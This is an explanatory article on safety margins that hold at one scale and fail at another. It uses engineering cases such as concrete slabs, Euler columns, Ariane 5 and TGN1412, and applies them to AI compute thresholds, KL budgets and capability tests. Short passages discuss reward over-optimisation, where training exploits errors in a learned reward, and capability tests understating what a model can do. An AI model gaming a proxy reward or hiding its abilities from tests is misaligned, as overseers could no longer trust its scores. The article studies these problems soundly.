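# AI safety margins that hold at one scale and may fail at another

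## What does it mean for a safety estimate to err on the safe side?

A safety margin is the gap between the conditions a designer plans for and the conditions in which harm begins. Engineers give a bridge more strength than its expected traffic requires, and nuclear operators plan for a larger radiation dose from an accident than they think likely. AI has similar margins. Lawmakers attach duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Developers limit how far training may move a model from an earlier version, and treat a low score on a test of dangerous skills as evidence that a release needs no extra safeguards.

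Each of these measures relies on a safety approximation, an estimate that stands in for a risk nobody can measure directly. Choosing one involves a trade-off between ease and accuracy. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) points out that regulators can measure training computation reliably, although it may be a poor guide to risk, while statistics on how people use a released model may track risk well but are hard to gather. Training computation can also be estimated before the model is built, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). For systems with no ground truth to check against, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes combining several indirect metrics and showing only that the system is no less safe than an accepted alternative.

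An approximate safety estimate will be wrong by some amount, but its users can tolerate the error if they know whether the estimate is too high or too low.

### Signed error and the crossover point

An estimate is conservative when it errs on the safe side. The Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide for the British nuclear industry, gives the example of a worker whose best-estimate dose in an accident is 15 millisieverts and whose conservatively assessed dose is 60. The guide calls the opposite, an approach that puts the result on the unsafe side, an "optimism".

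Signed error turns the distinction into a number:

$$\text{signed error} = \text{estimated risk} - \text{true risk}$$

A positive error is conservative and a negative one is optimistic. If the worker's true dose were 15 millisieverts, the assessment would have a signed error of +45. The true dose is uncertain, because the guide compares a cautious figure with a best estimate, which can also be wrong. Finding the sign of an error takes a second, better measurement, and the sign is only as reliable as that measurement. Some AI cases estimate value, such as the quality of a model's answers, and there a low estimate is the safe one. For these, the signed error is the true value minus the estimated value, so that positive still means conservative.

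Imagine a company that runs teams of identical AI agents. From experience with small teams, its engineers adopt the rule that a team will have four failures per 10,000 jobs for each agent in it. Suppose that the agents interfere with one another, and that the true number of failures per 10,000 jobs is half the square of the team's size.

| Agents in team | Estimated failures | True failures | Signed error | Estimate divided by truth |
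|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | +6 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | +8 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 24 | 18 | +6 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 32 | 32 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 40 | 50 | −10 | 0.8 |

The rule's calibration regime is the range the engineers drew their evidence from, which is teams of two to four agents. A team of four is one operating point, meaning the particular conditions under which someone sets or checks a margin. The signed error passes through zero at eight agents, the crossover point, and the rule is optimistic beyond it. Within the calibration regime the error rises from +6 to +8, so an engineer who watched only the error would conclude that the rule gets safer as teams grow. Over the same range, the ratio in the last column halves, and it keeps falling until the crossover.

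### Conservative about which quantity, over which conditions?

Calling a safety estimate "conservative" means little without specifying a quantity and a range. The International Atomic Energy Agency asks for both in *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019). Analysts who take a conservative approach must choose values that are unfavourable for a specific acceptance criterion, or stated limit, and values that are cautious for one criterion may not be cautious for another. Several deliberately cautious assumptions can cancel each other out. An assumption can also be conservative at the start of an accident and stop being conservative before it ends. Tests of a computer model should ideally cover every condition in which analysts intend to use the model, and its documentation should state the range in which it is valid.

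A short calculation shows how one set of numbers can err in both directions at once. In El-Shanawany (2014), in *Understanding Relative Risk*, two independent barriers protect a plant, and an accident requires both to fail. If they fail with probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, the plant fails with probability $p_A p_B$. While barrier A is out of service for maintenance, only B remains and the probability is $p_B$. Maintenance therefore multiplies the risk by

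$$\frac{p_B}{p_A p_B} = \frac{1}{p_A}.$$

An analyst who overstates $p_A$ to be careful will overstate the plant's total risk but understate the factor by which maintenance raises it. Suppose the best estimate for each barrier is one failure in 1,000 demands and the cautious estimate is one in 100. The cautious model puts the risk in normal running a hundred times too high, but it shows maintenance raising that risk 100-fold instead of 1,000-fold. With twelve hours of maintenance a year, the cautious model attributes 12% of the annual risk to those hours, while the best estimate attributes 58%. An operator who used the cautious model to decide how long a barrier may stay out of service would be relying on an optimistic figure for the relative effect of maintenance, even though the model is considered conservative.

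### Three outcomes away from the operating point

Tests on reinforced concrete show how a safety margin can disappear outside the range in which it was calibrated. Design codes contain formulas for the load at which a slab without vertical steel ties will crack diagonally and fail. The American formula of 2014 was essentially that of 1963, and the specimens behind it had an average depth of 340 mm. In *Shear Behaviour of Thick Slabs*, Collins, Quach and Bentz (2020) broke a strip 4 metres thick and compared it with shallower ones from the same laboratory. They divided measured strength by predicted strength, so a ratio above one is on the safe side. For the American formula, the ratio was 1.20 at an effective depth of 110 mm, stayed around one between roughly 260 and 450 mm, and fell to 0.68 at 925 mm and 0.38 at 3,840 mm.

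The estimate therefore goes from safe to unsafe as depth increases. The American code also multiplies the predicted strength by a separate reduction factor of 0.75, but this only increases the depth at which the estimate becomes unsafe. At 3,840 mm, the measured strength would still be about half the reduced prediction.

The Canadian formula, which allows for depth, fared differently in the same tests. Its ratio fell from 1.17 for the shallowest specimen to 1.01 for the deepest, with two in between at 0.98. The margin shrank to almost nothing but, on the whole, survived. Margins can also grow. *Size Effect of Slender and Thick Reinforced Concrete Members Without Transverse Reinforcement* (Girotto, Araújo and colleagues, 2026) reports computer simulations in which the revised American formula of 2019 had a ratio of 1.26 at 960 mm and 1.71 at 3,840 mm, which is safe but expensive. Girotto and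 colleagues write that the accuracy of the older formulas, which engineers had fitted to the tests they had, "cannot be assured beyond the calibration range".

The remaining possibility is that an estimate no longer helps anyone tell a high risk from a low one, which can happen even when the estimate isn't optimistic. The Safety Case Forum describes a dose calculation that multiplies three inputs, each ten times worse than its best estimate, so the result is 1,000 times too high. Almost any hazard looks serious when calculated this way. At one site, operators fitted an interlock to keep people away from fuel with a high assessed dose rate. When they tested it with real fuel, the door still opened because the actual radiation was too weak to trigger the lock.

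Evaluators need to monitor a shrinking margin and replace an uninformative estimate. A sign change is worse than either, because the estimate is then reassuring in the cases where the danger is greatest.

### Grades of evidence for a sign change

Claims that a margin changes sign rest on evidence of very different strength, and three grades are enough to keep them apart.

A sign change is *observed* when someone has compared the estimate with a better measurement on both sides of the crossover, as Collins and colleagues did. It is *proved possible* when it follows mathematically from stated assumptions. El-Shanawany's result belongs here: given independent barriers, overstating their failure probabilities must understate the relative effect of maintenance. Whether the barriers of a real plant are independent is a separate question, and a proof of this kind cannot settle it. Everything else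 is *conjectured*, including extrapolations that most experts would accept. The Wilshire Grand Center in Los Angeles stands on a foundation 5.4 metres thick, for which the 2014 American formula gives 3.8 times the strength that the Canadian one gives. The trend in the tests leaves little doubt about which is nearer the truth, but the thickest specimen in those tests was 4 metres. (The building's designers did allow for the effect of depth.)

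Evidence that a margin holds needs the same care. One beam 925 mm deep broke at slightly less than the strength the American code required, but well above that strength after the 0.75 reduction. Some engineers took this to mean that the formula was safe at that depth. Bazant and Yu (2009), in *Does Strength Test Satisfying Code Requirement for Nominal Strength Justify Ignoring Size Effect*, replied that beams of the same depth vary in strength, so testing one does not show how weak others may be. Assuming that the strength of deep beams varies as much as that of shallow ones, they calculated that ignoring the effect of depth raises the expected frequency of failure from about one in a million to about one in a thousand as beam depth increases from 0.2 to 1 metre.

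### The AI quantities behind the margins

This vocabulary comes from engineering. The AI cases come from separate literatures on regulation, training methods and model testing, where it seldom appears. AI researchers have borrowed the safety case from engineering, which is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds that safety cases for AI alignment differ considerably from those in established safety-critical industries.

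*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) is unusual in treating conservatism as a quantity to set. Its AI system chooses the action with the highest value of $U - \lambda\Delta$, where $U$ is the action's usefulness, $\Delta$ is a penalty from an overseer, and $\lambda$ is the degree of conservatism. Setting $\lambda = B/\kappa$ is enough to rule out harm, where $B$ is the largest advantage in usefulness that any action has over a safe default, and $\kappa$ is the smallest penalty the overseer gives to any harmful action. The guarantee covers the actions used to determine $\kappa$. A new harmful action with a smaller penalty would lower $\kappa$, and the old $\lambda$ might no longer be large enough.

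**Training compute** is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) distinguishes FLOP from FLOPS, which measures hardware speed in operations per second. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives the two best-known legal thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above $10^{25}$ FLOP, and the former US Executive Order 14110 required reports above $10^{26}$ FLOP. Effective compute adjusts the count for better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same capability with half the operations, each operation counts double. Both differ from test-time compute, the computation a model uses while it runs, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes as growing in relative importance.

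A **reward model** is a learned function that scores a model's answers. It is used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) divides into three stages. Developers first train a language model on example answers, which produces the reference policy (a "policy" is a model's way of choosing its output). People then compare pairs of its answers, and developers fit the reward model to their choices. Finally, developers train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The score is a proxy reward because developers have no access to what people truly value. Experimenters get around this by treating a large reward model's score as the true reward, called the gold reward, and training a smaller reward model to imitate it. This set-up, which *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling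 for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) credits to Gao and colleagues, lets them compute the signed error exactly, but only relative to the gold model and not to human judgement.

**KL divergence**, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained policy $\pi$ has moved from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

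The sum runs over all possible answers $y$. Suppose there are only two, and the reference policy gives them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. After training each has probability 0.5. The divergence is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx -0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511.$$

It would be zero if training had changed nothing. The order matters: with the two distributions exchanged, the result is 0.368.

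Developers commonly subtract a multiple of this quantity from the reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) writes the adjusted reward as $r = r_\theta - \lambda_{\text{KL}} D_{\text{KL}}$, where $r_\theta$ is the reward model's score. With $\lambda_{\text{KL}} = 0.1$, the move in the example would reduce the reward by about 0.05. Developers can instead set a KL budget, a maximum divergence that training may not exceed. Both methods are meant to keep the language model near the kind of answers the reward model learned to score, using distance as an easily computed estimate of how misleading the score may be. Overoptimisation is the stage at which further gains in proxy reward bring losses in gold reward.

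**Capability tests** give a model tasks that require a dangerous skill, such as breaking into a computer network. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework with capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and deployment controls. A capability cutoff is the test result that triggers these controls. A model's score depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out its full ability through better instructions, software tools, more attempts or additional training. The score may therefore understate what the model can do.

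A quantity is **heavy-tailed** when the probability of a very large value falls more slowly than any exponential. For example, between $x = 10$ and $x = 20$, the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 if it equals $e^{-x}$, but only by a factor of four if it equals $1/x^2$. Samples can easily miss a heavy tail. In the Safety Case Forum's figures for the radioactivity of 10,000 consignments of waste, the mean was 0.3 gigabecquerels, 99% were at or below 3.4, and the highest was 29. A random sample of 100 would have had more than a one in three chance of containing nothing above 3.4. No finite list of measurements can prove that a tail is heavy in the strict sense, because the definition concerns values larger than any yet seen.

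## Why can a cautious estimate become an optimistic one?

A cautious estimate of risk can become optimistic when the estimate and the true risk respond differently to a change in conditions. The estimate may match or exceed the true risk at one operating point, then fall below it as the system grows, as optimisation gets stronger, or when someone moves the system to a new setting. Curvature, tail shape, an omitted variable, a new failure mode and selection can each cause this, and some accidents involve more than one.

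### Curvature

The rule for teams of AI agents went wrong because it was a straight line, while the true number of failures curved upward as half the square of the team's size. Such a curve is convex, which means that a straight line joining any two points on it never passes below the curve between those points. A concave curve bends the other way.

Suppose an engineer draws a line $L$ through two points on the true risk curve $f$, at $x=a$ and $x=b$. If $f$ is smooth, the signed error is

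$$L(x) - f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2} f''(\xi)\,(x-a)(b-x),$$

where $f''$ is the rate at which the slope changes and $\xi$ is some point in the range that $a$, $b$ and $x$ span. The product $(x-a)(b-x)$ is positive between the two points and negative outside them. For a convex risk, the line is therefore cautious between the points and optimistic beyond them. The agent rule meets the truth at zero and eight agents, and $f''$ is 1, so its error for $n$ agents is $\tfrac{1}{2}n(8-n)$.

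If the risk is concave, the signs are reversed. The line is then optimistic between the two points and cautious outside them.

A tangent matches a curve's height and slope at a single point. It never rises above a convex curve or falls below a concave one. Projecting the current trend of an accelerating risk in a straight line therefore gives an optimistic estimate from the start. The error is easy to miss at first because it grows with the square of the distance from the point of contact, at least while the curvature stays constant.

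A line fitted to many data points usually behaves like the line through two points. On a convex curve, the data lie above the fitted line at both ends and below it in the middle. An engineer can look for that pattern before extrapolating, although random scatter may hide it.

### Tail shape

Engineers often set a limit by assuming a normal distribution, or bell curve, and choosing a value that should rarely be exceeded. Suppose the losses they want to limit actually follow a Student t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom. This distribution is also bell-shaped, but it is heavy-tailed, because the probability of exceeding a large value $x$ falls roughly as $1/x^4$. Its variance is 2, so dividing its values by $\sqrt{2}$ gives it the same mean and variance as the standard normal distribution. An engineer could therefore measure the mean and variance correctly and still assume the wrong shape.

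| Level | Normal limit | True limit | Signed error | Intended share above limit | True share above normal limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.645 | 1.507 | +0.138 | 5% | 4.0% |
| 97.5% | 1.960 | 1.963 | −0.003 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 99% | 2.326 | 2.650 | −0.324 | 1% | 1.5% |
| 99.9% | 3.090 | 5.072 | −1.982 | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The loss limit calculated from a normal distribution is cautious at the 95% level and almost exact at 97.5%. At 99.9% it is far too low, and losses exceed it six times as often as intended. At 99.99% they exceed it 31 times as often as intended.

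The estimate is cautious at 95% and dangerous at 99.9% for the same reason. Because the two distributions have equal variance, the t distribution offsets its extra weight at the extremes with less weight at moderate distances, where the 95% limit falls. In a test of 1,000 cases, an engineer would expect about 50 losses above the 95% limit but find about 40, which looks like evidence of a margin. Passing a check at 95% doesn't show whether the estimate is cautious or optimistic further out. This matters for the rare failures of a deployed AI system, and for learned rewards whose errors may be heavy-tailed.

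### An omitted variable

An estimate can fit its evidence well because something important hardly varied while people were collecting that evidence. Let the true risk be $g(x,z)$, where $x$ is the size of the system and $z$ is a second influence that nobody recorded. Engineers calibrate their estimate while $z$ is close to some value $z_0$, and they add a margin $m$. The signed error is then

$$m - \big[g(x,z) - g(x,z_0)\big].$$

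If $z$ grows with $x$, the error changes sign once the effect of $z$ exceeds the margin, and the cautious estimate becomes an optimistic one. Collecting more data from the same calibration regime doesn't help much, because $z$ barely changes there.

The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost on 4 June 1996 because its software relied on an assumption that had held for the older Ariane 4. The software ran on the rocket's inertial reference units, which measure attitude and movement, and was practically the same on both rockets. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the accident to a variable called horizontal bias, which is related to the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software converted this variable from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Engineers had found seven variables for which such a conversion might fail, but they protected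 only four, to keep the computer's workload below a target of 80%. They left horizontal bias and two others unprotected because they reasoned that each was either physically limited or had "a large margin of safety".

They were right for Ariane 4, whose path during the first 40 seconds of flight kept the variable well below the limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the variable passed the limit in the backup unit, which shut down, and the active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer read the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and turned the nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket broke up.

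Horizontal velocity was the omitted variable. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables, and the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification. The backup unit made no difference, because backups protect against random hardware faults and both units were running the same software on the same flight. The calculation that failed wasn't needed after lift-off. On earlier models it allowed an interrupted countdown to restart quickly, which had happened once, in 1989.

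The units had passed their supplier's tests under environmental conditions beyond those expected on Ariane 5, but the supplier never tested them on the rocket's trajectory. Simulations of the whole flight used software models instead of the real units. The Board concluded that feeding a real unit simulated acceleration signals for the planned flight would have exposed the fault. Later simulations with the actual trajectory reproduced it. ESA's corrective measures included simulating real trajectories on the units' electronics, according to its *Ariane 501* (1996).

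### A drug dose calibrated on monkeys

In a London drug trial in March 2006, the omitted variable differed between species instead of growing with size. The drug, TGN1412, was an antibody designed to activate T cells, a type of immune cell, through a receptor called CD28. Sims reconstructs the choice of the first human dose in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL) and 1st dose*. The highest dose that showed no adverse effect in the animal studies was 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, equivalent to 16 milligrams per kilogram in humans. Guidance at the time called for dividing the human equivalent by a safety factor of at least 10. The developer divided it by 160, which gave a first dose of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram.

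*Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) describes a trial in which six healthy men received the antibody and all six had a severe inflammatory reaction within 90 minutes. Within 12 to 16 hours they were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys, although all survived. The infusions started ten minutes apart, but the first headaches took at least 50 minutes to appear, so most of the men had received the drug before anyone could see its effect on the first.

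Monkeys had seemed a good model for humans. *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* reports that the outer part of CD28 was identical in humans and all 25 monkeys examined, and that TGN1412 bound similarly to the T cells of both. But the monkeys' T cells lacked the calcium response that signals activation. The cells differed in how strongly they reacted once the drug had bound to them, and the dose calculation had no term for that difference. The biology may be more complicated, since *Living in LALA land?* argues that researchers seem to have underestimated the role of Fc receptors, which attach to the antibody's other end. The primate studies may also have given a warning. *TGN1412*, a later review, notes that they had shown a low-level release of cytokines, the signalling molecules behind the men's reaction.

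The direction of the error was foreseeable even without the full explanation. According to Science Business' *New approaches needed to make sure Phase I trials are safe*, the British government's expert group on the trial pointed out that a drug whose action is specific to one species will have weaker effects in others. Animal tests therefore tend to give an optimistic estimate of the safety of a drug aimed at a human receptor.

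Curvature also weakened the margin. In a simple model, the share of receptors that a drug occupies is

$$\frac{C}{C+K_d},$$

where $C$ is the drug's concentration and $K_d$ is the concentration that fills half of them. Sims gives 18.7 nanomoles per litre for $C$ at the dose used, and 1.88 for $K_d$, so about 90% of the receptors were occupied. At 16 milligrams per kilogram the same formula gives more than 99.9%. Dividing the dose by 160 had reduced the binding by only about a tenth, because the curve is almost flat at high doses.

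Sims, a member of an industry task force set up after the trial, recommended a second calculation alongside the toxicity one. It starts from the minimum anticipated biological effect level (MABEL), the lowest dose expected to have any effect in humans. Limiting receptor occupancy to 10% gave a dose of 0.001 milligrams per kilogram, a hundredth of what the men received. A laboratory experiment on human T cells, using the mouse antibody from which TGN1412 was derived, gave an estimate of about 0.003 milligrams per kilogram.

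European rules moved in the same direction. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) asks for a starting dose in healthy volunteers below the one expected to be pharmacologically active, unless the developer can give a robust scientific reason for a higher one. Safety factors must account for the shape of the dose–response curve and the relevance of the animals, and the guideline warns that a closely matching target does not necessarily mean comparable effects. Sims notes that however low a trial starts, increases will eventually bring the dose into the active range. The Agency wants the size of each increase to reflect the steepness of the curve and the uncertainty about it.

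### A new failure mode

When a system can fail in several ways, the evidence for a safety margin mostly concerns the type of failure that was most common under the conditions where the margin was calibrated. A different type can become the most common under other conditions, and an estimate based on the first won't account for it.

Leonhard Euler's formula for columns, from the eighteenth century, is a standard example. For a column with both ends fixed, it gives the stress at which the column bends sideways and collapses:

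$$\text{stress at failure} = \frac{4\pi^2 E}{(L/R)^2}$$

$E$ is the stiffness of the material, $L$ is the column's length, and $R$, the radius of gyration, measures how widely the column's cross-section spreads around its centre. The ratio $L/R$ is the slenderness. Euler's derivation assumes that stress stays proportional to strain, the amount by which the material deforms. In a stocky column, the steel softens and yields long before it reaches the stress the formula predicts.

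Basquin (1924), in *Tangent Modulus and the Strength of Steel Columns in Tests*, analysed more than 200 tests by the US Bureau of Standards. The table compares the measured strength of one column design with the strength predicted by Euler's formula, using Basquin's stiffness of 30 million pounds per square inch (psi) and Basquin's treatment of the ends as fixed. Suppose a designer halves Euler's figure for safety.

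| Slenderness | Measured strength (psi) | Euler's formula (psi) | Half of Euler's figure (psi) | Measured strength divided by half of Euler's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 155 | 26,200 | 49,300 | 24,600 | 1.06 |
| 120 | 28,300 | 82,200 | 41,100 | 0.69 |
| 85 | 31,200 | 163,900 | 82,000 | 0.38 |

At a slenderness of 155, the halved figure is slightly cautious. At 120, the column fails at 69% of the stress the designer considers safe, and at 85 it fails at 38%. At a slenderness of 20, the formula gives almost 3 million psi, but a column of similar design failed at 43,466 psi. The formula becomes less safe as columns get shorter, unlike the one for concrete slabs, which became less safe as the slabs got deeper.

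Euler's formula is accurate within its proper range. The Air Force Flight Dynamics Laboratory's *Analysis of Simple Columns* (1986), part of a US design manual, restricts it to columns that fail while stress and strain are still proportional. Under the manual, a steel column counts as long enough for the formula without further checks if its slenderness ratio is above 120, using only half the length when both ends are fixed. Calculated this way, the ratios for the columns in the table are 77.5, 60 and 42.5, and all three columns need a different method. The factor of two covered the formula's error for the most slender column only by chance.

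The usual correction replaces $E$ with the tangent modulus, the material's stiffness at the stress where the column fails, which drops as the steel softens. Basquin derived the tangent modulus from columns with a slenderness of 50 and used it to predict the strength of longer ones. The predictions were far better than Euler's, but on average they were 1,020 psi too high at a slenderness of 120 and 1,870 psi too high at 155. Fewer designs were tested at 155, and those columns came from a later batch. The Air Force manual describes the method as generally conservative, except for very short columns, where it overstates the strength. Basquin's results suggest that it can also overstate the strength of longer columns.

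### Selection

In the cases so far, conditions changed for reasons unrelated to the estimate. An optimiser, however, uses the estimate to choose among options, so it tends to pick those whose estimates are too favourable.

Suppose a program scores each option at its true value plus a random error, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. To be careful, the designer subtracts 2 from every score. For an option picked at random, the reduced score exceeds the true value only 2.3% of the time. Now suppose an optimiser picks the highest-scoring option from a set in which all the true values are equal.

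| Options searched | Average error in the highest score, before the deduction | Average signed error after the deduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +2.00 |
| 10 | 1.54 | +0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | −0.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | −1.24 |

(As these are estimates of value, a positive signed error means that the score is too low.)

The crossover from cautious to optimistic comes at just under 30 options, although the scoring method does not change. If the true values also vary, with a standard deviation of 1, then part of a high score reflects real quality and the crossover moves out to roughly 250 options. Testing the scores on any number of randomly chosen options would not reveal the problem unless the designer also worked out how searching affects the errors. Training a language model to maximise a learned reward is a search of this kind, over an enormous number of possible answers.

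Selection may also have contributed to the TGN1412 accident. *Living in LALA land?* mentions that developers chose the antibody because it could send a powerful signal to T cells. If they judged that ability on human cells, their choice would have favoured antibodies for which tests on monkeys, which are less responsive, were especially misleading. This is a conjecture, and the difference between the species would have been dangerous even without selection.

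### When is the sign guaranteed?

Mathematics can settle the sign of an error outside the calibration regime, provided that some assumption holds over the whole range of use.

Whether an estimate is cautious can depend on an assumption about which way the risk curve bends. If the true risk is concave everywhere, a tangent to it is cautious everywhere. If the risk is convex, a line through two points is cautious between them, so an engineer who wants a cautious estimate should measure at both ends of the intended range instead of extrapolating from the middle. A good fit to existing data does not show that the curve keeps bending the same way where nobody has measured it, so the argument has to come from an understanding of what causes the risk.

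If an estimate is at or above the true risk at one size, a proof that it rises at least as fast as the true risk at every larger size also guarantees that it stays cautious. Observing a rise in the signed error (the estimate minus the true risk) is much weaker evidence than proving one, since the agent rule's error also rose before it fell.

The remaining approach is a worst-case bound, which takes the highest risk that any member of a stated set can have. It is cautious for every member, including one that an optimiser picks out. For example, Cantelli's inequality states that a quantity with mean 0 and variance 1 exceeds a positive value $k$ with probability at most

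$$\frac{1}{1+k^2},$$

whatever the shape of its distribution. A limit of 31.6 is therefore enough at the 99.9% level for the normal distribution, the rescaled t distribution and every other distribution with that mean and variance. It is also more than six times the 5.07 that the t distribution needs and ten times the normal limit, so it could be too expensive to use. The bound fails if the true variance is larger than the assumed one, and some heavy-tailed distributions have no finite variance at all.

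A worst-case bound holds only for the set of cases it covers, so the description of that set is part of the safety measure. The margin on Ariane 4's software held for every path that Ariane 4 could fly in its first 40 seconds, but the specification of the inertial units did not include that restriction. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board argued that stating such restrictions should be mandatory for every mission-critical device, and that doing so would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory.

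## Do training-compute thresholds still catch the models they were meant to catch?

Laws that use training compute to single out powerful AI models each set a fixed number of operations as the threshold, but the number a developer needs to reach a given level of ability changes every year. This leaves a gap like the one in the specification for Ariane 4's inertial units.

### What each threshold triggers

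The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, would reach that total in about 29 days. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that a model will cross it. The developer must also test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

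The European Commission's guidelines, which are not legally binding, set a lower threshold of $10^{23}$ FLOP. A model above it normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its developer must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. According to the Commission, $10^{23}$ FLOP is typical for training a model with one billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on a large dataset. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token (a word or fragment of a word), so $10^{23}$ FLOP would train such a model on about 17 trillion tokens.

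California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations to publish their approach to catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents. The federal Executive Order 14110 used the same threshold until a later order revoked it in January 2025 (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

The $10^{25}$ FLOP threshold also dates from 2023. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large models, lists GPT-4, released by OpenAI that March, as the first model above it. Negotiators reached their final agreement on the Act in December, so they had roughly one generation of models to calibrate the threshold on. Article 51, which sets the threshold, includes no calculation linking it to any particular harm. The Act's explanatory text, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, describes the figure as an "initial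 threshold" that should change with algorithms and hardware.

### Has the European figure changed?

The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without a new law. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision.

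LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026. In April, however, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had not committed to an update.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), passed in July, also left the figure unchanged. It amended much of the AI Act but not Articles 51 to 55. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July, still sets the threshold at $10^{25}$. The rules for general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. An undated Commission page, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*,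 describes the threshold as "currently under review".

### Conservative about harm or about rank

A compute threshold is conservative if every model able to cause the harm lies above it. Let $T$ be the threshold and $F(t)$ the smallest amount of training compute with which anyone could build a harmful model, $t$ years after lawmakers chose $T$. The signed error, in powers of ten, is

$$\log_{10}\frac{F(t)}{T}.$$

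It is positive while the least demanding harmful model still lies above the threshold. Suppose that better algorithms divide the required compute by $g$ every year. The signed error is then

$$\log_{10}\frac{F(0)}{T} - t\log_{10} g,$$

which falls by the same amount each year and reaches zero when $t = \log(F(0)/T)/\log g$. If a harmful model would have needed $10^{26}$ FLOP at the start, a threshold of $10^{25}$ has a tenfold margin. With $g = 3$ that margin lasts about two years and one month.

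The Act, however, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard is relative, so the ability it requires rises whenever the leading models improve. According to Ansari, training compute at the frontier has doubled about every six months, or quadrupled each year. The table starts with the largest training run exactly at the threshold and assumes that the compute needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor of three each year.

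| Years later | Largest training run (FLOP) | Compute needed to match the original leading model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10^{25}$ | $10^{25}$ |
| 1 | $4.0 \times 10^{25}$ | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ |
| 2 | $1.6 \times 10^{26}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ |
| 3 | $6.4 \times 10^{26}$ | $3.7 \times 10^{23}$ |

After three years, a model at the threshold has a sixty-fourth of the leader's training compute, yet the law presumes that anything slightly larger ranks with the leader. Meanwhile, the compute needed to match the original leader has fallen to a twenty-seventh of the threshold. The threshold therefore catches more models that are no longer near the top, which wastes effort, and misses more models as capable as the original leader, which is dangerous.

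Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. If regulators raised it to $10^{26}$ in the third year, the largest run would use only 6.4 times the threshold, but a model matching the original leader could use 1/270 of it.

Whether a threshold should rise or fall therefore depends on its purpose. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends using a threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models and advises against trying to track a particular level of capability over time. Such a threshold has to rise with the frontier. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers a government ban on training above a threshold, intended to prevent catastrophically dangerous models. That threshold would have to fall as algorithms improve.

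A threshold based on rank protects only briefly against a fixed danger. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) compared AI models on many benchmarks and placed the top ten within about 0.2 units of one another on a common scale of capability. The frontier was advancing by 0.55 units a year, so the tenth-best model was less than five months behind the best. If a dangerous skill first appeared in the leading model and spread at the same rate, models outside the regulated group could have it within months.

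### How fast does the required compute fall?

Ho and colleagues estimated the rate from benchmark results for 179 models. They related a model's capability $C$ to its training compute $F$ by

$$C = k\ln F + b,$$

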